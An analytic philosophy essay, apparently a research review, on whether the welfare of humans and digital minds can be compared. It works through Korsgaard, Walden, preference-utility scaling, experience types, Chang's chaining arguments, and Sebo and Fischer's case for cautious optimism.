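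Both explanations allow definite rankings of other pairs. Talentlessi is worse than Mozart whether Michelangelo and Mozart are on a par or a borderline case, and a digital life full of agony could be worse than a happy human one on either explanation. So if the best human life and some digital life form a hard case, it doesn't follow that the best human life forms one with every digital life.

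## Reasons to think lives of different kinds cannot be compared

Ignorance, vagueness and parity are rival explanations of why two lives are hard to rank, and each assumes that one standard applies to both. Four arguments challenge this assumption for a human life and a digital one, or suggest that no standard could rank them. The first starts from the claim that everything good is good for somebody, and the second from the claim that each kind of being has its own way of doing well. The third relies on the mathematics of preference, and the fourth on possible differences between biological and digital experience.

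### Value that is always value for somebody

Many people think that humans are more important than other animals, and point out that in an emergency we would usually save the human. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, thinks the trouble with this view is not exactly that it is false, but that it "makes almost no sense whatever". Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everything good is good for some creature, and everything important is important to some creature.
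2. So the claim that humans are more important than squirrels is incomplete until we say to whom.
3. Humans may be more important to humans, and squirrels to squirrels, but there is no further point of view from which to rank all the creatures to whom things matter.
4. So it makes almost no sense to ask which creatures are more important absolutely.

Korsgaard calls value "tethered" because the value of a thing depends on the creature for whom it is good. She doesn't think this makes value merely relative, since something good for one creature can also be worth bringing about from everyone's point of view. She thinks this is all we should want from the idea of absolute value. Human good could therefore still be more important absolutely, if it mattered more even from the other animals' own points of view. In a review of Korsgaard's book *Fellow Creatures*, Bernstein asks whether anyone could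 seriously hold that part of what is good for a mountain goat is that humans get what is good for humans. Korsgaard thinks this could be plausible only to someone who believes that human good is the purpose of the whole world.

The first premise rests on an account of goodness that Korsgaard takes from Aristotle. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife to cut, but only from the point of view of people who want to cut things. A living thing works to keep itself going. An animal does this partly by finding things pleasant or painful and acting on those feelings, so that whatever helps it to function becomes something it pursues for its own sake. On this account, things first became good in the sense that matters morally when animals evolved. Bernstein adds that if machines turned out to experience the world in this way, they would count as animals in Korsgaard's sense. Her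 argument would then imply that neither humans nor these digital minds are more important than the other.

This conclusion is a claim of noncomparability. If Korsgaard is right, "important, though not to anyone" does not apply to a human, just as "tasty" does not apply to the number nine. But the covering consideration is importance, not how good a life is for its subject.

Korsgaard also thinks that if a change is good for me and bad for you, we cannot say whether the result is better, only that it is better for me and worse for you. On her view, we may make a change in the name of the good only if it harms nobody. This is close to the rule under which (10, 9) and (9, 10) were incomparable in Ann and Ben's case. Her view makes the outcomes with and without a change that is good for me and bad for you incomparable, because "better" applies to some pairs of outcomes but no positive relation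 holds between these two.

Neither conclusion prevents us from comparing welfare. Every debt is somebody's, but one person can still owe more than another. In the same way, you can fare better than I do even if my welfare is good only for me and yours only for you. Welfare may lack the common unit that debts have, but that would be a separate reason to doubt the comparison, and it doesn't follow from value being tethered to individuals.

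Korsgaard herself seems to accept comparisons of this sort in *On the Value of People and Animals*. She observes that if I give up a small pleasure now for a great one later, I am compensated. If someone sacrifices my pleasures because yours will be greater, nobody is compensated, since I only lose and you have given up nothing. In arguing this way, she assumes that your pleasures can be greater than mine. She even says that one life cannot replace another when it "contains more value than the other".

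Korsgaard's explanation of why we might save the human also relies on her view that having a self is a matter of degree. An animal becomes fearful if people often beat it and confident if they treat it well. Animals also learn, make friends, and return to burrows they have dug. The more an animal's past shapes its outlook, the more unified its self is, and the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life rather than just a series of good or bad moments. Something can matter to you only to the extent that there is a "you", so an animal with a less unified self may lose less by dying.

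Korsgaard is less sure that the same is true of pain, and in a footnote she says she is ambivalent about the conclusion as a whole. She also points out that some animals may suffer more than we do because they don't know that their pain will soon be over. But all these remarks compare how bad something is for one creature with how bad it is for another. If any of them is true, we can sometimes compare welfare between kinds even though all value is tethered.

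A digital mind that remembered everything and pursued the same projects for centuries could have a more unified self than any human, and some things might matter more to it as a result, but one that ran for five minutes and kept no memories would have little to lose from deletion. This is an extrapolation, since Korsgaard's examples are humans and animals, but her reasoning does not seem to be restricted to biological creatures.

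Korsgaard's critics have mostly attacked what she says about outcomes. Saunders, in another review of *Fellow Creatures*, imagines a world whose only inhabitant is a blob-fish. Korsgaard's view implies that our world is better for its inhabitants and the other world is better for the blob-fish, but neither is better than the other. Saunders finds this implausible because our world has more individuals, more species, more diversity, and humans. Even if he is right, none of these differences is a reason to think any human fares better than the fish.

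A more troubling case is two worlds with entirely different inhabitants, all in agony in one and all happy in the other. Korsgaard's view implies that the second world is no better, which is hard to believe. It also implies that a future containing only happy digital minds is no better than one containing only miserable humans.

Other critics grant that value is tethered but deny that this rules out totals. They could say that things are good only because we value them, and that one of the things we value is the total amount of pleasure. Or they could say that a total is good because each pleasure in it is good for the individual who has it. Korsgaard would answer that the total isn't good for anyone. That is true, but the total could still be good unless her first premise applies to totals as well as to the pleasures in them, and these critics have no reason to grant that it does.

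Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, objects to a different part of Korsgaard's theory. Korsgaard argues that people who act rationally must regard the satisfaction of their natural inclinations as good, and so must value all sentient beings, not only rational ones. Birch replies that we can value ourselves as sentient beings, and often do, but that rational action doesn't require it. A strict Kantian could value food, comfort and freedom from pain only because they keep us able to reason. If Birch is right, Korsgaard hasn't shown that we must care about a digital mind that feels but does not reason. That is a serious problem for her ethics, but it doesn't affect whether we can rank the welfare of different creatures.

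### The worth of persons

The claim that persons have incomparable value is easy to confuse with a claim about the welfare of different subjects. Kant held that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Korsgaard extends dignity to animals and takes it to be a non-comparative value, so no one can have more of it than anyone else. Dignity in this sense is the value of the person or animal, not their welfare, so two patients may have the same dignity although one is in much more pain.

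Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, defends a version of the claim using the example of Helen, who can save either one person or two others. Walden objects to any comparison of the three people's value, including the apparently harmless claim that they are equal. Helen might naturally start from that claim and add up the values to conclude that the two together have more value than the one. Many philosophers object to the adding rather than to the comparison.

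Walden starts from the idea that calling one thing more valuable than another commits us to principles about when we would exchange one for the other, which presuppose that we could end up without either of them. Suppose that you and I go sailing. Captain Bligh may be a better sailor than you, but he couldn't be a better partner for *our* sail, because it wouldn't be our sail without you. Walden calls an activity rigid if it consists of particular people doing something together. When we deliberate about a rigid activity, we assume that those people take part, but when we compare their value, we assume that they might not, so we can't consistently do both.

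Walden then argues that moral reasoning is a rigid activity. On the view of morality he favours, reasoning morally means holding ourselves accountable to the other members of our moral community. If Helen wonders whether she may borrow Greg's car without asking him to take her aunt to hospital, it matters that she is answerable to Greg in particular. The people Helen could save are also her partners in moral reasoning, so she cannot compare their value within that reasoning.

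One worry about the argument is that people seem able to step outside a rigid activity easily. A crew can discuss, for example, what to do if a sick sailor dies. Walden replies that the crew is then deliberating about a different activity, which only the survivors would take part in. But if the crew can switch activities so easily, perhaps Helen can too. Walden recognises this problem, and relies on his account of morality to show that Helen must stay within the rigid activity to reason morally at all. Anyone who thinks of morality as promoting good outcomes will reject that account.

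Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish the sort of incomparability at issue here. Walden says that his thesis allows comparisons between persons to be true and only forbids us to rely on them in moral reasoning. He also says that his argument doesn't depend on whether parity exists. And the thesis concerns what persons are worth, so Helen could still judge that one of the three would lose more by dying.

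Walden suggests that if the value of persons is incomparable, the claims they can make on us probably are too. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might have stronger claims to resources because they could benefit more from them. If Walden were right about claims, this inference would fail even if digital minds could benefit more.

### Standards set by a form of life

The argument from forms of life applies more directly to welfare:

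1. How well a life goes for its subject is how well the subject does by the standard of its own form of life, the way of living characteristic of its kind.
2. Elephants and ants have different forms of life, and so different standards.
3. One life goes better than another only if it does so by a standard that applies to both.
4. So an elephant can fare well or badly, and so can an ant, but neither can fare better than the other.

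Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, relies on the first premise when she rejects the idea that human lives are better than animal lives because they contain art, music and science. These things aren't good for an animal that can't appreciate them, so its life is no worse without them. Giving the animal a very different nature wouldn't help it either, because this would amount to replacing it with another animal. By the same reasoning, a human life is no worse for lacking the intellectual pleasures of a vast digital mind, and the digital mind's life is no worse for lacking meals or a childhood.

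If the argument is sound, it shows that lives of different kinds are noncomparable. An elephant and an ant can both fare well, while a pocket calculator cannot. But on this view "faring well" refers to one thing in an elephant and another in an ant, much as "long" refers to time for a seminar and distance for a street. Neither kind of faring well applies to both animals. Someone who thinks that faring well is a single consideration, which different kinds satisfy in different ways, would need a further argument to show even incomparability.

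The point about art isn't enough by itself to show that lives of different kinds cannot be compared. A cave fish isn't worse off for never seeing a sunset, but a starving cave fish may be worse off than a well-fed dog. Korsgaard allows in *Fellow Creatures* that where the same things, such as food and water, are good for two creatures, we can compare how well supplied they are. Humans and digital minds may share fewer goods, but freedom from pain is an obvious candidate if digital minds can feel pain.

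The third premise is a bigger problem, because creatures can meet the standard of their kind to a greater or lesser degree, and this seems to be something they have in common. The word "large" works in a similar way. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant, but it is larger *for a mouse* than the elephant is *for an elephant*. If welfare is like plain size, there is one scale for all kinds and the first premise is false. If welfare is like being large for one's kind, the conclusion doesn't follow, because we can still compare how well two creatures do by their own standards, and a thriving ant would fare better than an elephant dying of thirst.

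A defender could reply that this only shows which animal is the more successful specimen, not which one has the life that is better for it. But according to the first premise, faring well just is living well by the standard of one's kind, so it is hard to see what the comparison leaves out. A better reply is that these degrees are rough. A form of life includes many things, such as health, company and raising young, and there may be no measure of how much of one makes up for a lack of another. We could then say that some creatures flourish and others barely cope, without being able to rank all those in between. This is a good reason to expect no common unit, but not to expect noncomparability.

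If welfare is measured by degrees of flourishing, and nothing can do better than to flourish fully as the kind of thing it is, then no digital life could be better for its subject than a fully flourishing human life is for the human. But a digital mind could still be a super-beneficiary if a few pennies' worth of electricity took it from bare existence to full flourishing, while the same improvement in a human life cost a fortune.

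It is also unclear which kind a designed mind belongs to. Elephants share an ancestry and a typical course of life, which we can use to judge what is good for an elephant. A digital mind might have been written last week, exist in a million copies, and be updated tomorrow. If every design counts as a separate kind, designers could make a mind whose form of life consists in wanting a red button pressed once, and it would flourish as soon as somebody pressed the button. An update might also turn the mind into a different kind of being, and on Korsgaard's view about changing an animal's nature, this would replace the mind instead of benefiting it. If all digital minds count as one kind, it is hard to imagine what standard for a good life they could share.

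Korsgaard distinguishes a defective member of a kind from a member of a different kind. On her view, a human who has lost the ability to reason is defective, because humans are supposed to function rationally, but a dog that doesn't reason is not. It is unclear how to apply this distinction to a digital mind that feels no curiosity. Its designers may have wanted it to be curious, but their wishes don't determine what is good for it. As Korsgaard says of a farmer and his cow, a life can be good from somebody else's point of view without being good for the creature that lives it.

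The most natural way to classify digital minds is by how they work, such as what they feel, remember and care about. But a digital mind that works just like a human one would then share the human form of life, and the argument would give no reason to think their lives are incomparable. Suppose we then altered that mind in small steps until it was alien. Either its kind changes at some exact step, or "kind" is vague and there is no definite point at which comparison with humans stops being possible. Vagueness doesn't prove that the alien mind is comparable with us, any more than it proves that one grain of sand is a heap. But the argument can't apply to digital minds as a group.

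### Strength of preference

Desire theorists can do without forms of life, since any being with preferences can have them satisfied. Their difficulty is to say how much satisfying a given preference benefits someone. The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. How good a life is for its subject depends on how far it satisfies the subject's preferences, with stronger preferences counting for more.
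2. There is nothing more to the strength of a preference than what the subject's choices between gambles reveal.
3. Those choices determine a utility scale only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point.

It follows that there is no fact about whether one being's preference is stronger than another's.

The third premise is a mathematical fact about the scales that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method produces. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday to a concert, and a concert to an evening at home. Give the evening at home a utility of 0 and the holiday a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between the concert and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the holiday and a 40 per cent chance of staying at home, the concert has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose a digital mind prefers conversation with a friend to a puzzle, and a puzzle to idleness, and is indifferent between the puzzle and a gamble with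 a 60 per cent chance of conversation and a 40 per cent chance of idleness. If idleness is 0 and conversation is 1, the puzzle is 0.6.

These utilities do not show that the concert and the puzzle benefit the two equally. We chose the numbers 0 and 1, and rescaling either individual's utilities from u to a·u + b, with a positive, leaves the choices they represent unchanged. Within the digital mind's own life, the step from idleness to the puzzle is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as large as the step from the puzzle to the conversation, whatever a and b are. But the ratio of its first step to the woman's is (0.6·a_d)/(0.6·a_h), or a_d/a_h, where a_d and a_h are the multipliers for the digital mind and the woman, and no choice that either of them makes will reveal this ratio. To compare their levels of welfare, we would also need to know the b for each.

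John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, the best way to combine different people's utilities is to take a weighted sum of them. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, his theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Without its second premise, this argument shows only that choices supply no common unit or common zero. A common unit might come from somewhere else, and we can sometimes rank things without one, as with oatmeal and cereal. With the second premise, incomparability follows, because no fact could then make one being's gain larger than, smaller than, or equal to another's.

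The second premise seems too strong, because the same reasoning applies to any two humans. If it were right, there would be no fact about whether a man with a severed artery wants a doctor more than his neighbour with a paper cut does. Some economists have accepted this, but few people would. Shulman and Bostrom mention that choices between gambles leave out the emotional side of desire, which we rely on intuitively when we judge how strongly we or other people want something. Normalising everyone's utilities to give each agent equal say would share out influence without showing whose preference is stronger.

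So the argument is no stronger for a human and a digital mind than for two humans. In practice, however, the missing information may be much harder to find. We learn how much people want things partly from signs such as smiling, stress and close attention. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably have similar dispositions. But if designers can add or remove these signs at will, a digital mind's apparent desperation for a puzzle may be better evidence of its designers' choices than of how much it wants the puzzle.

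### Experiences of different types

Hedonists would say that what matters is how pleasant or painful the mind's experiences are, whatever it chooses or displays. A sceptic can then question whether human and digital feelings belong on one scale:

1. How good or bad an experience is for its subject depends on its intensity.
2. Two experiences can be ranked by intensity only if they are of the same type.
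3. The pleasures and pains of biological creatures are of the same type as one another, but digital pleasures and pains would be of a different type.
4. So we cannot rank digital experiences and biological ones by intensity.

The third premise is somewhat plausible at first. Pain in dogs and pain in humans have a common evolutionary origin, arise in similar nervous systems, and help protect the body from injury in similar ways. A state that leads a machine to avoid something might share only this protective function with pain, and even that only loosely. We also need these similarities to estimate how intense a feeling is. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so we have to rely on signs, such as how much information an animal's brain processes, and we trust these signs because we expect similar brains to produce similar feelings.

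But a lack of trustworthy signs only keeps us from knowing how the experiences compare. A digital mind's agony might be far worse than a stubbed toe even if no human could ever find out. The argument supports incomparability only if the second premise is about the facts, not our evidence.

Read that way, the premise is doubtful. A toothache and an embarrassing memory feel nothing alike, but someone who has both can usually say which is worse. The sceptic could reply that this comparison is possible only because both experiences occur in one mind, whereas nobody has both a human pain and a digital one. But a severe toothache in someone who has never felt embarrassed is surely worse than a neighbour's mild embarrassment, so experiences in different minds don't need to feel alike to be comparable. If the sceptic says that toothache and embarrassment still belong to one broader type, they would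 have to explain why digital pain doesn't belong to it too.

We can compare very different feelings by how much of a mind's attention they take up. Shulman and Bostrom consider the suggestion that a feeling is as intense as possible when it captures all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern. If this were right, intensity would be the same sort of thing in any mind that has attention, whatever the mind is made of, and it would have a maximum that humans might already reach in the worst pain. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that there is such a maximum, because a larger mind that is "more conscious" might contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. But we would need a measure other than the share of attention to say how much more it contains.

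The third premise also depends on what determines the type of an experience, which nobody knows. If it is the physical material, silicon minds might all have experiences of a different type from ours. If it is the way a mind is organised, a detailed digital copy of a human brain would have experiences of the human type, and the argument would apply only to digital minds with an unfamiliar design.

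Those are also the minds for which Shulman and Bostrom's claims are most ambitious. They suggest that evolution has matched the intensity of feelings to the strength of the behaviour they need to motivate. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal gains it nearly as much, so extreme pain may have been more likely to evolve than extreme pleasure. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torments. But the link between intensity and behaviour is supposed to be a product of evolution, and a designed mind might react violently while feeling very little. So even if such pleasures are possible, a digital mind's behaviour would be weak evidence that it had them.

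If the second and third premises are both true, a human pleasure and a digital pleasure are incomparable in intensity. This affects only one of the things that make a life good according to objective list theorists, and much more according to hedonists, though hedonists can still compare some lives. A digital life full of pleasure would presumably be better for its subject than a human life full of pain is for the human, because we can rank those two without knowing how intense the pleasure or the pain is.

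## Reasons to think human and digital lives can be roughly compared

Some comparisons between a human life and a digital one look easy, even to people who doubt that we can rank the two in general. The easiest cases involve a digital mind that is almost the same as a human one, or one whose life is so bad that the details hardly matter. It is harder to say how far these judgements extend to digital minds that are unlike us and doing well.

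### Copies and extremes

Suppose that someone scans a woman's brain and runs an exact digital copy of it. Saad (2025) describes progress towards detailed emulation of the human brain as modest and thinks it may take decades, so this is a thought experiment for now. If the copy has welfare, and if feelings depend on how a mind is organised and not on what it is made of, then the copy's toothache is as bad as the woman's would be. If a toothache would be less bad for her than a broken leg, then the copy's toothache is also less bad than her broken leg. So, on these assumptions, anyone who accepts comparisons within one life should accept them between a person and an exact copy. Michael St. Jules makes this point in a comment on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*.

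That commentary expresses some doubt, because the same brain might feel a different pain in a different body or environment. Surroundings matter even more if hedonism is false. The woman wants her husband to love her. If the copy has a simulated husband who feels nothing, the same desire goes unsatisfied. An exact copy of a mind therefore need not have an equally good life. But the goods the copy lacks are all human goods, so comparing the two lives is no harder than comparing the life of a happily married woman with that of a woman whose husband is deceiving her.

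Suppose engineers make some of the copy's simulated neurons that contribute to the unpleasantness of pain less sensitive, changing nothing else. If the woman and the copy touch the same hot pan, the copy's pain is presumably no worse than hers, and probably milder. St. Jules suggests that we could say roughly how much milder by finding two of the woman's own pains, one slightly worse than the copy's and one slightly less bad. He doubts that the difference has an exact size.

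Extreme pairs are easy to compare. Suppose a digital mind shares nothing with us except the capacity to suffer, and is in agony from the moment someone starts it until someone deletes it. A woman with good health, close friends and work she loves surely has a life that is better for her than the digital mind's life is for it. We can see this without an exchange rate between human and digital welfare, because the digital life is worse than nothing for its subject and the woman's life is much better than nothing for her.

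The fact that one life is above zero and the other below it shows which is better only if the same covering consideration applies to both. A sceptic who thinks that human and digital lives each have their own standard of faring well would deny that it does. A warm day is above zero and an overdrawn bank account is below it, but the warm day isn't greater than the bank balance. This logical point is fair, but nobody is tempted to rank the weather against a bank balance, whereas almost everybody would rank these two lives without hesitation. If the lives were noncomparable, ranking them would be as confused as ranking the weather against a bank balance.

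We may also be able to grade pains in a way that applies to any sort of mind. St. Jules mentions the Welfare Footprint Project, which calls a pain disabling if it never leaves the sufferer's attention, and excruciating if it drives the sufferer to take risks or behave in ways that seem irrational. Any mind that has attention and makes choices could have pains of these grades, so we could at least rank pains across such minds. Very simple minds are a problem for this approach, because a creature that couldn't weigh one interest against another might abandon everything else whenever it felt any pain, and all its pains would then count as excruciating.

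### From a human copy to an alien mind

The harder cases are digital minds that are unlike us and live well. Chang's chaining argument suggests a way to reach them from the easy ones. Take one flourishing human life and an exact digital copy of the person who lives it. Then alter the copy a little at a time, asking after each change whether we can still compare its life with the human's. The changes could go in this order:

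1. Speed. Run the copy slightly faster, then faster again, until it gets through eighty years of experience in a month.
2. Length. Add one ordinary good day to its life, then another, until it has eight hundred years of experience.
3. Boredom. Slow the rate at which its pleasures fade with repetition, until it never tires of anything.
4. New goods. Give it a faint sense of something that no human can perceive, then strengthen that sense. Let it share memories directly with other minds, at first for a moment and eventually all the time.

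A series of minds can run in small steps from one very like a human's to a digital mind that is fast, ancient and never bored. The earliest minds are so like the human's that we need no special argument to compare their lives with a human life. By Chang's principle, a small change in a single respect can't end comparability. If every step in the series is such a change, then the life of the last mind is also comparable with the human's.

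Not every step has to make the life better. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could get more well-being than we do if they were designed not to get used to pleasures. The commentary for Arb Research replies that such a mind might get stuck repeating one pleasure for ever. A hedonist could still think its life wonderful, but someone who thinks the best lives balance different goods would not. Chang allows that a slight improvement in one respect can make something worse overall, as when too much pleasure unbalances a life. Her principle requires only that some comparison still holds, whichever life it favours.

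The fourth stage is the weakest part of the chain. A mind with even a faint new sense has a good that its predecessor lacked, so the two differ in more than the amount of a single good. Chang exempts such cases from her principle. These steps are also the most likely to change what kind of being the mind is, and someone who thinks each kind has its own standard of welfare will say that the lives before and after such a change can't be compared.

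Chang offers two repairs. One is to give the earlier members of the series a small or inferior amount of the new good, so that they all have the same goods to different degrees. Here, that would mean giving the copy a faint version of the new sense at the start. But then it would no longer be an exact copy of a human, and the chain relied on the easy comparison between the human and an exact copy. Even if the sense were faint enough to ignore, Boot's complaint about insignificant amounts would apply, because being able to ignore a trace of a good doesn't show that we can weigh a lot of it against other things.

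Chang's other repair starts with a good alien life and a good human life. The alien life is improved in small steps until it is superb, and the human life is worsened in small steps until it is wretched. The superb alien life is clearly comparable with the wretched human one. By the principle, the lives remain comparable as we undo the improvements to the alien life and the damage to the human life, so the two original lives are comparable too. No step needs to add a new good or turn one kind of being into another. A shorter version starts with a digital mind in agony and eases its suffering until it flourishes.

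This approach avoids the problem of new goods but is open to Boot's main objection. Comparing a superb life with a wretched one doesn't require weighing digital goods against human ones, whereas comparing two good lives does. The chain from the human copy has the opposite problem, because its early steps involve goods we know how to weigh, but its later steps introduce goods we may not know how to weigh.

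Either chain may also be a sorites, as Elson argues the original is. The worry is more serious here than it was for Mozart and Michelangelo, because anyone who thinks human lives can be compared only with other human lives has a reason to expect comparability to end somewhere along the chain. The boundary of a kind is also likely to be vague. The chains make it plausible that we can compare ourselves with digital minds fairly similar to ours, but they are much less persuasive about the minds at the far end.

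### Vaguer, or only more uncertain

St. Jules accepts the start of such a chain but expects it to weaken gradually. He thinks comparisons between individuals are vague, with narrow limits on the vagueness when their minds produce feelings in similar ways, and wide limits or none when their minds do so in very different ways.

The limits widen because the imprecision in each step adds up. Suppose one change to a mind makes a certain pain worse by between 2 and 5 units on the original mind's scale, and there is no fact about exactly how much. Another change makes the pain milder by between 1 and 4 units. Together, the changes leave the pain somewhere between 2 units milder and 4 units worse, so there is no fact about whether it has become worse. A second pair of such changes would leave it between 4 units milder and 8 units worse.

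Longer chains don't always have wider limits. If engineers make a change and then reverse it, the mind is exactly as it was, so the net difference is zero. Sometimes we could also narrow the limits by using several chains between the same two minds. Suppose one chain shows that the alien's pain is between 2 units milder and 4 units worse than the human's, and another shows that it is between 1 and 9 units worse. Together they show that the alien's pain is between 1 and 4 units worse, whereas the first chain alone left open which pain was worse.

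If every change in a chain makes the experience more intense, we can rank the first and last experiences without using numbers. St. Jules thinks such chains almost never connect animals of different species, and perhaps never connect two members of the same species, because brains differ in so many ways. He is also doubtful about comparing vertebrates with invertebrates, since their common ancestors were very probably not conscious. Digital minds designed from scratch wouldn't share a conscious ancestor with us either. But engineers could copy a human brain and make only changes that intensify its experiences. St. Jules thinks that if enough digital minds were or could be made this way, they might support Shulman and Bostrom's argument.

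The opposing view is that comparisons get more uncertain as minds get less alike, but never become impossible. For example, we might be confident that a particular person's welfare right now is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a typical waking human. For a nematode worm, the range might run from 10⁻¹⁷ to 1. That range is so wide that it is almost useless, but on this view a true value still lies within it.

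Browning (2023) argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that data about animals' welfare support more than one conclusion. Two animals' measurements may differ because their welfare differs or because welfare affects the measurements differently in each animal, and we can't tell which. For example, one hen may have more of a stress hormone than another because she is suffering more, or because her body releases more of it for the same amount of suffering. There could be a fact about which hen is worse off even if no measurement revealed it.

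If there is a true ratio between a digital mind's pain and ours, we can assign probabilities to its possible values and take an average, and further research may narrow the range. If there is no such ratio, we have no values to assign probabilities to.

A commenter on the forum post *How much welfare total capacity might digital minds have* complains that people discuss how many digital minds there will be and whether they will be conscious, but not how much welfare each would have, which could vary hugely between types. For biological organisms, the commenter tried assuming that welfare is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human would then have a thousandth of the human's welfare if the power is one half, a millionth if it is one, and a trillionth if it is two. Someone who thinks the comparison is only uncertain must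 think that there is a right power, or some other right formula, whereas someone who thinks it is vague can say that nothing makes any particular power right.

The comparison depends mainly on whether intensity is a quantity like mass, which any two objects have in definite amounts however different they are. If it is, the comparison has a definite answer, and we are only uncertain what it is. But perhaps "more intense" gets its meaning from comparisons one mind makes between its own experiences, and we extend it to other minds because they resemble that one. The phrase would then naturally become vaguer as the resemblance fades. The second view seems more plausible for very alien minds, because it is hard to say what would make any one ratio of intensities the true one. Even so, much of our difficulty in comparing ourselves with actual digital minds would still come from ignorance.

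### Sebo and Fischer on comparing across substrates

Sebo and Fischer (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, ask whether we could ever compare welfare well enough for practical use between minds that run on different substrates, or materials, such as living cells and silicon chips. They imagine Jeff, who has a paper cut, and a series of other patients with severed arteries. A doctor should obviously treat Bob, a human, before Jeff, and it is fairly clear that Rob, a dog, should also come before Jeff. The last patient, Fob, is a virtual human with a virtual severed artery. Sebo and Fischer don't insist that Fob has more at stake than Jeff, but they say the question is important if there is a non-negligible chance that Fob is suffering.

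Comparison is difficult partly because nobody knows which theory of welfare is right. Sebo and Fischer suggest that researchers could estimate how likely each theory is and how much welfare a being has according to each, and then combine the results. But this seems to raise the problem of exchange rates again, because researchers would have to decide how much pleasure under hedonism is equivalent to a given amount of desire satisfaction under a desire theory.

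Another difficulty is that some beings may be capable of more welfare than others. Sebo and Fischer use a scale from −1 to 1 and suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it could be, its welfare is 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09. If the ant is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be, its welfare is 0.5 × (−0.009) = −0.0045. So the elephant is worse off, although the ant is much worse off relative to its own range.

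These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a rough estimate can be enough to tell which animal is worse off. The elephant's welfare is twenty times further below zero than the ant's, so even if we had underestimated the ant's range by a factor of ten, the elephant would still be worse off.

We wouldn't need to estimate welfare ranges if every being had the same one. According to Sebo and Fischer, Višak argues that animals have equal capacities for welfare. The commentary for Arb Research similarly suggests that the most intense pleasures and pains are equally intense in every conscious mind. St. Jules objects that individuals may differ in how their worst pain compares with their best pleasure. Suppose that Ann's worst pain is 20 times as intense as her best pleasure, and Ben's is 40 times as intense as his. If we set each person's worst pain at −1 and best pleasure at 1, feeling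 nothing is about 0.90 for Ann and 0.95 for Ben. The scale would then imply that Ben is better off than Ann when neither feels anything. The commentary's author conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the idea.

Sebo and Fischer also recognise that digital feelings might differ in type from ours, which would make some comparisons between substrates impossible even in principle. They still recommend "cautious optimism" for four reasons.

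The first reason is that sceptics have been wrong before. Some experts thought that nobody could compare the welfare of two humans, and others thought the same about two species. In both cases researchers found similarities that made rough comparisons possible, so Sebo and Fischer think we should expect the same with digital minds. But two cases are a short track record, and methods for comparing species are still new and disputed. The similarities in both cases also came from a shared evolutionary history. Digital minds lack that history, although some might share our psychology because their designers copied it.

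They also point out that comparisons can be useful without being precise or complete. If a house is burning down and we can save either an elephant or an ant, it is enough to know that the elephant is somewhat likely to suffer somewhat more. Sometimes we only need to know an experience's valence, meaning whether it is good or bad for its subject. If moving some digital minds to another data centre would make them happier and affect nobody else, we could recommend the move without knowing how their happiness compares with ours. Sebo and Fischer also consider a harder case, in which a physical house containing an ant and a virtual house containing a virtual human are both burning, and ask whether a firefighter should toss a coin or decide by cognitive complexity and lifespan.

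This seems to be their best reason for optimism, since a rough sign only has to be better than chance. But knowing the valence won't help us rank a good digital life against a good human one, and there we may have no idea whether our rough signs are better than chance.

AI systems might also be able to tell us about their experiences, which ants can't do. Sebo and Fischer think it is reasonable to distrust such testimony now, but that progress in AI safety and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, could make it more trustworthy. Researchers have begun to test both what AI systems say and what they do, as in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025). If the two agreed, we would have some reason to believe a model's account of what it prefers, but we still wouldn't know how strong its preferences were compared with ours.

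We can compare two people's ratings of their pain from 1 to 10 because we assume that humans are capable of roughly the same amount of pain. We can't assume this about a digital mind, so we couldn't compare its ratings with ours in the same way, even if they were honest. An altered digital copy of a human might make the comparison easier, because it could remember how a burn felt before the latest change and tell us how one feels now. St. Jules considers this possibility but isn't sure that the answers would be valid.

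Their last reason is that welfare may not consist only of feelings, which nobody else can observe. If it consists partly of satisfied desires or other goods, some of it may be easier to observe. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems have well-being on desire theories and objective list theories, although the systems seem not to be conscious. They also place animals and machines on one spectrum of behavioural complexity, with microbes near one end and adult humans at the other. They place language agents, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act, close to the human end, and self-driving cars considerably further away.

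Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that their arguments don't show that AI systems can have welfare without consciousness. Even if they do, a being's place on a spectrum of complexity doesn't measure its welfare, since a being with complex behaviour can have a miserable life.

Being able to observe welfare also doesn't guarantee that we can compare it. One of the theories Sebo and Fischer have in mind gives each species its own list of goods. We might easily see whether a digital mind had the goods on its list, but comparison would still be doubtful because each kind has a different list.

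Sebo and Fischer think that research on these comparisons would be worthwhile even if it were much more likely than not to fail, because so many lives could depend on it. They explicitly deny that the importance of the comparisons makes them likely to be possible. Their argument is therefore a better reason to look for ways of comparing human and digital lives than to expect that we will find them.

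### How large an improvement breaks a tie

The small-improvement test is most interesting when the two lives are both good but very different. Suppose a schoolteacher lives to eighty-five, with a happy marriage, a garden and hundreds of grateful pupils. A digital mind spends three hundred years exploring mathematical structures it perceives as vividly as we see colours, and shares its memories with other minds. Suppose neither life is better for its subject than the other, and one more enjoyable discovery wouldn't make the digital life better than the teacher's. Then, by the small-improvement test, the two lives are not equally good either.

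We learn more by making the improvement larger. If one extra discovery doesn't make the digital life better than the teacher's, perhaps ten thousand would. Two lives can be on a par even if a large enough improvement would make one of them better, just as a few dollars may not make a legal career better than a musical one although a few million might. But if the goods in the digital life didn't weigh against the teacher's marriage and friendships at all, the digital life would never become better than the teacher's, however many discoveries we added.

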